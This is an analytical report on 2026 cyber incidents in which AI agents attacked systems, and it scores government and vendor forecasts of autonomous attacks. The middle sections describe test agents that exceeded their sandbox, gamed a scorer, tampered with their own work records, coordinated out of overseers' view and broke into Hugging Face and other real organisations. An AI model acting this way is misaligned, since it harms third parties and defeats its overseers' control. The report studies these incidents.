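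On the checklist, exploit_agent meets the first two items. It comes close to meeting the sixth, starting the next campaign, because a new update can set off an attack with nobody present. But the update is only a trigger, like a timer, and exploit_agent decides only whether a flaw is exploitable, which is a narrower judgement than whether another campaign is worthwhile.

In other cases in the same report, humans and AI divided the work differently. In August 2026, attackers used language models against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. According to Information Age, the models tested known flaws and compiled lists of targets, and the campaign hit hundreds of organisations. The agents may have picked these victims, but only from among PaperCut's customers. Google also saw attackers use publicly available agent frameworks to target a US aerospace organisation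 and to scan organisations in Asia. These attackers mostly automated particular steps of an intrusion.

### A campaign recorded on the operator's own server

Investigators have seen one smaller campaign from the operator's side. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the server of a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent tasks to an agent over the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the hacker asked the agent to share some files, it shared the entire home directory, including the logs of its own attacks.

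In one log from 7 May 2026, an agent chose both the flaws and the victims. It started with a flaw in a tool for building AI applications, found 84 installations online and identified one that ran a vulnerable version. The attack failed because that installation lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent decided that the product was too rare to be worth more effort, compared ten families of software by how widely they were used, and searched for popular public exploits. It chose a workflow program with about 647,000 installations online, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled roughly 100 of the Chinese installations, examined about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It could not exploit any of the three because the relevant forms required a login, and a scan of more than 50 others found no better target.

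In this session, the agent gave up on one target and selected another after reviewing why it had failed. That is the closest any of these cases comes to an agent starting its own next campaign, although it was still working on its original task. Unit 42 recovered no further human input after the instruction that set that task. Unit 42 describes the result as a working end-to-end attack capability, which overstates it somewhat, because the session compromised nobody. The same hacker stole data from three organisations and gained control of 11 other systems through manual attacks. The results aren't directly comparable, because the person and the agent attacked different software, but they show why this operator might have kept working by hand.

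The case also shows that the choice of model can matter in real crime, because the same hacker, with similar aims, got different responses from different models. The hacker tried several before relying on DeepSeek's, which carried out attacks for minutes or hours at a time without refusing. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it links to the campaign.

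### The cases against the checklist

"Partly" in the table means that the agent made some of the choices or that a person had to approve them. "Not shown" means that the published evidence doesn't establish who decided.

| Case | 1. Technical steps | 2. Flaws | 3. Victims | 4. Servers and credentials | 5. Extortion and payment | 6. Next campaign | 7. Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extortion, 2025 | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | No | No |
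| GTG-1002, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Does not apply | No | No |
| Credential theft, 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| DeepSeek agent, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Does not apply | Partly | No |

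The entries for servers and credentials are "Partly" where agents gathered passwords or created accounts inside a victim's network. There is no evidence that an agent rented its own servers in any of these cases. The DeepSeek agent gets "Partly" for victims because it chose which systems to probe, although the hacker's first task may have limited the search to China.

No agent in the table clearly chose the aim. Agents handled the technical steps in nearly every case, and no other kind of decision passed to them as often. This is probably partly because technical steps are the easiest to document. But three of the "No" entries for victims and aims rest on positive evidence that people decided, including the targets that GTG-1002's operators typed in. The removal test gives a similar result. If the operators had vanished, GTG-1002 would have stopped at the first step that needed their approval,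 whereas exploit_agent might have continued until its keys or server stopped working. None of the reports describes an agent replacing a lost server or finding new money to continue.

### What incident reports cannot show

Investigators rarely see the operator's instructions, and even a server full of logs may not contain all of them. The hacker in Unit 42's report had emptied some directories after use and deleted at least one list of targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the operator stepped in during an attack or stayed out. If an operator who stepped in would leave no recoverable trace 60% of the time, finding no trace raises the probability that the operator stayed out from 50% to only about 63%. Investigators would need a more complete record, such as every message between the operator and the agent, for the lack of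 a trace to be convincing evidence that the operator stayed out.

An AI company with access to the conversations has a better view of the instructions, but only those given to its own models. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for GTG-1002. Its records can show that an operator typed in a target, but not the meeting where somebody chose it. No AI company has a record of the work that exploit_agent gave to locally hosted models.

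The companies that publish these reports benefit from announcing a "first", because each sells something that a frightened customer might buy. Anthropic claimed the first documented cyberattack largely carried out without human intervention at scale, Sysdig the first agentic ransomware, and Google the first full automation of finding and exploiting flaws. All three claims can be true because each describes something slightly different. On the day Google released its November report, it also published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes Google's AI defence product. Anthropic's report recommends AI for defence, and Unit 42's lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes.

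Some details in the companies' reports weaken their own claims of autonomy, which is a reason to trust those details more than the headlines. Anthropic published the false credentials and the human approvals, and Sysdig published its doubts about the payment address. Independent investigators could test the rest if companies released the agents' logs with the victims' details removed. For now, outsiders mostly have to accept each company's reading of evidence that only it has seen.

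The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic's systems detected GTG-1002 because its attacks went on long enough, and the exploit_agent and DeepSeek campaigns were discovered because their operators left their servers open. Riley reports Google's view that agents acting without restrictions are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail. Reports may therefore overstate how much of AI-driven crime is highly autonomous, since a careful person who uses an agent for a few steps attracts less attention. They may also miss the most capable autonomous campaigns, if those are quiet enough. The cases can show that an agent has made a particular kind of decision at least once, but not how often this happens.

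## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody told to break in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as AI-driven "end to end" and likens it to attacks the security industry had forecast. The company had logs of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model the agents ran on. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Either way, it assumed that an attacker was using the agents, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

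Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking a test of hacking ability, and nobody at the company had told them to attack Hugging Face.

### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and a specified flaw in it. To pass, the agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in the second week of July and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet.

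Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board inside OpenAI's systems. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

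The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would probably have been enough. But they inferred from ExploitGym's research paper that the scoring software would check their records and disqualify any agent that had not got the flag by the intended route. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to get around it, including by tampering with the records of their own work. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. By the next afternoon, most of the agents on the board were attacking Hugging Face to look for stored data from other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scoring worked.

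OpenAI (2026) initially explained the attack as a search for test solutions. METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason for joining was to learn about the scorer, but some agents joined to get particular solutions or shared credentials.

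Nobody outside the board organised the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, the agents had copied four of its private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure.

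This record is far more complete than the ones investigators had for the criminal campaigns, because it includes the instructions, the agents' reasoning and most of their messages. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they could not run experiments on the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

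### What people at OpenAI had decided

People at OpenAI chose the test, the models and the computers they ran on. They turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. They also gave the agents no direct internet access. No one chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents did not need a person's approval before acting.

OpenAI staff unknowingly missed chances to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the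 company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

People made those choices, and a different one in June or July would probably have prevented the break-in. The choices explain why the agents were in a position to attack somebody, but they do little to explain why the agents attacked or why they picked Hugging Face. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started on the same test, only about 700 took part.

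Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July some of them took control of the machine they were running on and moved into connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports that these agents then took administrator-level control of a group of its cloud computers and obtained credentials for several internal services. They may also have exposed a small part of its research systems to the internet. An alert about the 19 July activity led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier, so human oversight at OpenAI played no part in stopping that attack.

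### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

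In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

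In its July report, Anthropic regarded the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the agents' reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. By September it had tested that explanation by restarting the agents from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the cases to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a sentence about permitted targets might have prevented that break-in. The people who wrote the instructions contributed more to the harm in the Opus case than in the Mythos one.

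Testing whether instructions screen off a model's dispositions requires keeping the instructions the same while changing the model, and these tests come close to that. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The instructions therefore didn't screen off the models' dispositions, at least in the simulation. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate against real systems could be lower.

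The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives similar figures from the live internet. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, and the volunteer refused. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs that used the other five models. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and this may explain some of the difference between models.

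### Supplying the aim and supplying the means

The table compares the Hugging Face break-in with GTG-1002, the state espionage campaign of 2025, using the seven decisions from the checklist.

| Decision | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical steps | Agent | Agents |
| 2. Which flaws to use | Agent found them, people approved their use | Agents |
| 3. Which victims | People | Agents |
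| 4. Servers, accounts and credentials | Agent gathered credentials, people supplied the rest | Agents found credentials and used strangers' accounts, OpenAI supplied the computers that ran the models |
| 5. Extortion terms and payment | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 6. Starting the next campaign | People | Agents moved to new targets unprompted, but OpenAI started every run |
| 7. The aim itself | People chose espionage | OpenAI chose the test, agents chose to cheat on it |

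The people behind GTG-1002 had an unlawful aim and hid it from the agent, which supplied the means. At OpenAI, people gave agents a lawful aim, and the agents pursued it by means that would be criminal if a person used them. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, treats the two cases as one trend because neither needed a skilled human operator. This makes sense for defenders, who must stop the same kinds of intrusion either way, but it obscures whether people had an unlawful aim, which is the difference that matters most for the question of human direction.

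The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in. No one told the agents to cheat, but their goal was still related to their work, since a test rewards a passing score. Anthropic likewise found no sign in its cases of goals beyond the assigned task. Like the agent whose operator says only "make money", OpenAI's agents had a goal, a free choice of method and a willingness to harm strangers. But that operator might welcome the crime, while OpenAI gained nothing, because the cheating would have made its test results worthless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which seems right.

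The break-in also passes only part of the removal test. The agents carried on for days without direction, but activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many of their runs had ended. They had not found computers of their own to keep running on, so they would not have lasted a month without OpenAI.

### How unusual the setting was

Tests that ask for hacking are weak evidence about agents in general. An agent that OpenAI has told to break into one machine, with its safeguards off, is more likely to go on to attack a stranger's machine than an agent that is doing someone's accounts. Impossible tasks probably made such attacks more likely, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use.

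However, in some of OpenAI's earlier cases, the assigned task had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to force its way onto the internet through an internal service. Five days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the motivations of AI agents, told Shepparton News that cheating on such tasks is more concerning than cheating only on hacking tests. His point is fair, because ordinary work often involves missing files and blocked websites. But these agents were in OpenAI's research environment, which lacked some of the monitoring that the company uses for its released products.

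### A route with no criminal operator

If a person had done what the agents did to Hugging Face, it would have been a computer crime. But a crime needs someone who can be held legally responsible, and serious offences usually also require intent or recklessness. An AI agent is not a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Staff might be liable if they were careless enough, but that would be for their own conduct, not the agents'. On a strict reading, the incident was therefore not AI-driven crime, so a forecast about "crime" could exclude it while a forecast about "autonomous attacks" included it.

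Predictions about criminals handing over more of their work don't cover break-ins that nobody ordered, because they depend on what criminals trust agents to do and whether that is profitable. Within days, the OpenAI agents took over choosing the victim, the flaws to exploit and the technical steps, although the company had no wish to attack anyone. How often this happens depends on how many capable agents companies run, what those agents can reach and how they behave when a task is blocked. Arresting criminals or banning their accounts would not prevent such break-ins, but better isolation, monitoring and training of agents might.

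Even a very low rate of break-ins per run can matter when agents run many times. The three cases in Anthropic's first review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 such runs. The real figure could be far higher or lower, because all six runs came from a few tests with the same configuration mistake.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell the two routes apart. In the five days before OpenAI came forward, anyone counting autonomous attacks from victims' reports would have attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a criminal or a state. Such counts may also miss other break-ins entirely. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its first three cases, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion.

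## What threat reports predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Governments, police bodies and security companies usually predict attacks that somebody wants to carry out, so a break-in that nobody ordered is a poor test of their predictions. The criminal and espionage campaigns are a better test, but only if the prediction names both an event that outsiders could recognise and a date by which it should happen, and several of the boldest predictions lack one or the other.

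### What "unlikely" means to the NCSC

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, words its predictions more carefully than anyone else in this group. It uses the British government intelligence analysts' shared "probability yardstick", which assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase for likelihood.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
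| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The agency uses "unlikely" for events more probable than the word suggests in ordinary speech. If it judges well, about three in ten of the events it calls unlikely will happen, so when one does, that is weak evidence that the agency got the odds wrong.

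These distinctions often disappear before a prediction reaches the public. In November 2026, the NCSC rated one kind of attack on critical infrastructure "highly likely" by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) called it "likely" in the summary, which would be a lower band on the yardstick, and presented it as certain in the headline. The headline of the agency's own press release, *Cyber chief*, similarly has the UK "facing" such attacks within two years.

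### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The agency judged that the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025, and that AI would mainly help attackers write deceptive emails, research targets and sort stolen data. Finding flaws, writing exploits and spreading through a network would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term, so any help from AI with these tasks would go mostly to attackers who were already capable.

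The part of this judgement that gave a date held, since nobody has reported an advanced AI-run operation from 2024. The rest was less accurate. The NCSC expected AI to give the most capable states "minimal uplift" in spreading through a network, and novices none. In September 2025, still within the forecast's two years, GTG-1002's operators had Claude do most of this work. The uplift was well above minimal, although human expertise still mattered because the operators approved the important steps.

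The agency also wrongly expected that sophisticated attackers would need high-quality data, such as a large store of malicious software, to train their own models. GTG-1002 used a commercial coding agent instead. The agency did state in its assessment that it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI and that this assumption needed regular review, which makes the error easier to diagnose.

The next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. It contains the official prediction closest to the question of human direction, which is that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" is unlikely up to 2027, a probability of 25 to 35% on the yardstick. The NCSC then stated more firmly, without giving a probability, that "[s]killed cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." It added that these actors would almost certainly keep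 experimenting with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting flaws.

The deadline is ambiguous because "to 2027" could mean until the year begins, which is less than a month away, or until it ends. The NCSC also said technical surprise was likely, which is a sensible warning but makes the forecast a little harder to prove wrong.

In the same document, the NCSC also observed that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. In August 2026, according to Riley, researchers using language models produced working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. The AI-assisted campaign against PaperCut's customers was under way four days after disclosure. The prediction looks right, although raw counts of new exploits can exaggerate the change. Otto reports that hundreds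 of supposed exploits appeared within days of two fixes to the programming language PHP in October, but most didn't work.

### Whether exploit_agent refutes the 2025 judgement

To refute the judgement, an attack would have to be fully automated, end-to-end and advanced. Google's exploit_agent turned published fixes into attacks without asking for approval, so the break-in was fully automated. The attack wasn't clearly end-to-end, because a person may have run the scripts used after the break-in and probably chose which websites to target.

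It is harder to decide whether exploit_agent was advanced, because the NCSC never defines the word, even in its glossary. Elsewhere in the document, the NCSC associates advanced operations with highly capable states that have the money, data and expertise to get the most out of AI, and zero-day research with skilled attackers. It discusses exploiting known flaws separately, and says AI would almost certainly make this easier for attackers in general. exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had fixes, so it was probably not advanced as the NCSC uses the word.

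exploit_agent is therefore consistent with the judgement, because it is a good match for the experiments with automated exploitation that the NCSC expected. But since the forecast doesn't define "advanced", people could also discount almost any later attack by deciding afterwards that it wasn't advanced enough. The forecast would have been much easier to test if it had required an unknown flaw or a well-defended victim.

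In the Hugging Face break-in, agents kept an intrusion going for days with nobody directing them, which seriously weakens the NCSC's claim that skilled people will *need* to stay involved. The forecast is less affected, because it was about attackers, and no attacker was involved. The agents also ran largely on an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which criminals could not have rented.

Two more recent statements from the agency fit this reading. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools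 gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

The NCSC's tone had changed a week later, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. The post followed news that two models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one describes the tools that attackers use now and the later one describes the best models. If attackers get models that good, the 2025 judgement will probably no longer hold, even with the qualifier "advanced".

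### Reports that full automation had not happened yet

Some official and company statements that readers treat as forecasts only describe the present. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts, said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack, partly because agents lose track of what they are doing during long sequences of actions. The statement was accurate even though GTG-1002 was already public, because its operators had approved the main steps.

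The explanation became outdated sooner than the observation did. By July, JADEPUFFER had repaired its own errors in the middle of an attack, and OpenAI's agents had worked together for days through a message board. Neither case shows that a single agent can reliably keep track of a long attack, but the message board suggests that agents can partly make up for poor memory by writing things down.

In early September 2026, Google reported that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, described attackers as only starting to incorporate agents. Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google announced exploit_agent as a case in which a fully autonomous pipeline had been used against real targets.

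Attackers did not necessarily achieve full automation between those two dates. The September report covered activity that Google had tracked in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE, so its evidence was already more than two months old. The attackers may also have built exploit_agent well before Google found their server. A statement such as "We have not seen it" is useful, but it reflects only what one company's investigators have found and can lag behind events by months.

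Europol, the EU's police agency, made the most far-reaching official remark. Its March 2025 assessment of serious and organised crime raised the possibility that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. The AI would then presumably choose the aim, one of the seven decisions on the checklist, which no agent has clearly done in a reported criminal campaign. Europol said only that this could happen and gave no date or probability, so the remark is best read as describing a danger, and nothing that has happened so far counts for or against it.

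### What security companies predicted for 2026

In their annual predictions in late 2025, many security companies expected 2026 to be the year of autonomous attacks. Trend Micro's prediction was among the most sweeping. Knowles (2025), in *AI-powered cybercrime to become fully automated by 2026*, reports that the company expected AI to manage every stage of a ransomware attack, including identifying victims and negotiating through chatbots. Ryan Flores, who leads its forward-looking threat research, predicted that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry and became a fully automated one".

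With less than four weeks of 2026 left, that has not happened. Cybercrime is still a service industry, which now includes the resellers of illegal model access that the NCSC described in November. Flores also predicted that agents would "discover, exploit, and monetise weaknesses without human input". exploit_agent did the first two, but there is no evidence that it made money by itself. JADEPUFFER left a ransom note but lost the key. Trend Micro's *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, the report behind the coverage, also contains milder wording, such as agents acting "with growing autonomy". That has clearly come true, but such a mild prediction was very likely to.

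The security company Armis set an earlier deadline, predicting that by mid-2026 at least one major global enterprise would "fall to a breach caused or significantly advanced by" a fully autonomous AI agent (Armis, 2025). The phrase "significantly advanced by" allows for a person to have run the rest of the attack. On that reading, GTG-1002 may have fulfilled the prediction before Armis made it.

If Armis's prediction is read more strictly, to require that the agent caused the breach, no case before July 2026 clearly matches it. In the credential theft case Google reported from the second quarter, a person probably broke in first, and Google didn't name the victim. The Hugging Face break-in came in the second week of July, which might count as "mid-2026" on a generous reading. But Armis had in mind a lone attacker with the power of a state, and Hugging Face may not count as a major global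 enterprise.

The prediction also changed as it circulated. Freeman (2025), Armis's head of threat intelligence, had published it with the same wording on 18 November, in a piece titled *2026*. Assured (2025) published a near-identical passage on 9 December, but in that version the organisation would "collapse" because of the breach. This is a far stronger claim, because most companies survive a breach. No major company is known to have collapsed because of an attack by an AI agent.

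Kirsty Paine, a field chief technology officer at the software company Splunk, was more specific about timing, predicting in a comment for Tech Monitor that the first "fully AI-enabled" attack would come in 2026, "as early as March/April". Paine was extrapolating from two cases. Ukraine's cyber response team had reported malicious software in August 2025 that contained prompts instead of fixed commands and asked a language model what to do on each machine, and Anthropic had then reported GTG-1002.

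Paine's "as early as" gave only the earliest date, so the lack of a known case in March or April doesn't count against the prediction. The year was right if an automated break-in counts as a "fully AI-enabled" attack, but that is still unproven if AI must also have chosen the victim and carried out whatever followed the break-in. This prediction has probably fared best of the vendor predictions about autonomy, partly because one attack was enough to fulfill it.

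BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026* collects predictions of widely varying quality from 17 people in the industry. Loris Degioanni, the founder of Sysdig, expected zero-days and automated exploitation to surge, and automated exploitation to become attackers' default method. Exploited zero-days did surge. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. It is much less clear whether automated exploitation has become the default. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell described attacks that "require no human oversight" as though they already existed, so his statement is not a forecast.

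Vendors can make testable forecasts. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, for example, predicted the first publicly acknowledged material breach of a Fortune 500 company caused by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads. His forecast is not about whether an operator is still in charge, but it specifies the kind of victim, the cause, the severity and how the public would find out. Of these, Armis specified only the kind of victim with any clarity.

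### The predictions scored

The table covers predictions and leaves out statements about the present, such as Google's in September. The verdicts are as of 5 December 2026.

| Source | Deadline | What it predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | Start of 2025 | More advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised" before then | Held |
| NCSC, January 2024 | About January 2026 | Exploit writing and spread through networks still rely on human expertise | Partly held, but agents took over much of the expert work |
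| Europol, March 2025 | None | Autonomous AI could lead to AI-controlled criminal networks | Impossible to score |
| NCSC, May 2025 | "To 2027" | "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attacks unlikely | Still standing, with weaker support |
| NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | Even less time between disclosure and exploitation | Correct so far |
| Trend Micro, November 2025 | End of 2026 | Cybercrime becomes fully automated, including extortion | Wrong as worded, partly right about break-ins |
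| Armis, late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Major enterprise falls to a breach "caused or significantly advanced by" an autonomous agent | Too vague to settle, no clear case if the agent must be the cause |
| Paine in Tech Monitor, late 2025 | End of 2026 | First "fully AI-enabled" attack | Right if a break-in is enough |
| Degioanni in BetaNews, late 2025 | End of 2026 | Surge in zero-days, with automated exploitation the default | Right about the surge, default not shown |

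Some of these verdicts could change. Investigators may yet find a campaign from spring 2026 that fits Armis's description. The verdict on Trend Micro is less likely to change, because one new case can't confirm a claim about cybercrime as a whole.

### What this kind of evidence is worth

The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as published research and advice from industry. According to Tech Monitor, the minister Pat McFadden described the May 2025 assessment as a declassified intelligence assessment when the government released it. An agency that can read some attackers' messages may know things about their plans that victims' records wouldn't show. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, so they have to judge the agency by whether its predictions come true.

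Secret intelligence is also of limited use in forecasting when criminals will be able to leave an AI agent unsupervised. It can reveal what hackers are doing now and what they want to do next, but the timing depends mostly on how quickly AI models improve, and intercepted conversations between criminals are poor evidence of that. The January 2024 assessment described the attackers of the time well but wrongly assumed that the models would change slowly.

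Security companies have useful information, since many of them see attacks on thousands of customers. But they have the same commercial interest in their predictions as in their incident reports, and nobody penalises them for being wrong. They rarely give probabilities, and they often join a cautious claim to a dramatic one so that they can point to whichever turns out better. The same company may also announce the event it forecast, as Sysdig did when it predicted automated exploitation for 2026 and then announced JADEPUFFER in July. Verdicts from people who made no forecast are therefore preferable.

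When many people make predictions, at least one can easily be right by chance. If each of the 17 people in the BetaNews article had made one prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 83% (1 − 0.9^17). A vendor who was right about 2026 may therefore have been lucky, and we would need several years of that vendor's predictions to tell.

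Official bodies have interests too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's annual review set out a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million more for a national network of defensive AI agents. An agency with new programmes to justify has a reason to stress the threat. But the NCSC's May 2025 judgement was cautious and did not add to alarm, which makes it more credible than a warning from the same source would be.

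### Late, early or describing different events

To some extent, officials expected change too late and vendors expected it too early. AI helped with the technical core of an attack sooner than the NCSC predicted in 2024, and Trend Micro expected an entire industry to change within 13 months.

These forecasts mostly described different events, though. The NCSC's 2025 judgement concerned the most sophisticated attacks, automated from start to finish. Paine's prediction required only one attack, of any quality. Armis's required an attack in which an agent played a large part, and Trend Micro's covered every stage of ordinary crime. The four forecasters could have agreed completely about what would happen in 2026 and still made these predictions, except for Trend Micro's claim about the whole industry.

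The forecasts differ less when compared on a single event. Vendors who expected an automated break-in through a known flaw in 2026, with no person approving the steps, were right. The NCSC never called this unlikely, and it had predicted experiments of this kind in 2025. Trend Micro expected it to become normal in 2026 for an agent to run a campaign in which it also picks the victims freely, negotiates and collects the money, but there is still no documented example. The vendors were roughly on time about the technical side of crime but early about the commercial side, which includes decisions about victims and money.

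### Predictions that are still open

The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends its projections to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two predictions from the agency's annual review of November 2026. The agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to achieve their geopolitical goals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a third prediction, that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028.

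All three predictions could come true while people remain in charge. "AI-powered malware" would presumably include software like that reported by Ukraine in 2025, which queries a language model for its next command, even if a person chose the victim and set the ransom. The ransomware prediction also depends on whether criminals are willing to attack infrastructure, which many groups forbid their affiliates to do. If a prediction came true, it would show that AI had become a normal part of serious attacks, but it would be very little evidence of who makes the decisions.

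Other warnings have shorter deadlines and vaguer wording. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence within months rather than years. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin notes that officials had by then seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick, so it is unclear how confident Horne was. But the number of incidents can be checked, because the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant ones in the year to August 2026 and should publish a comparable figure in late 2027.

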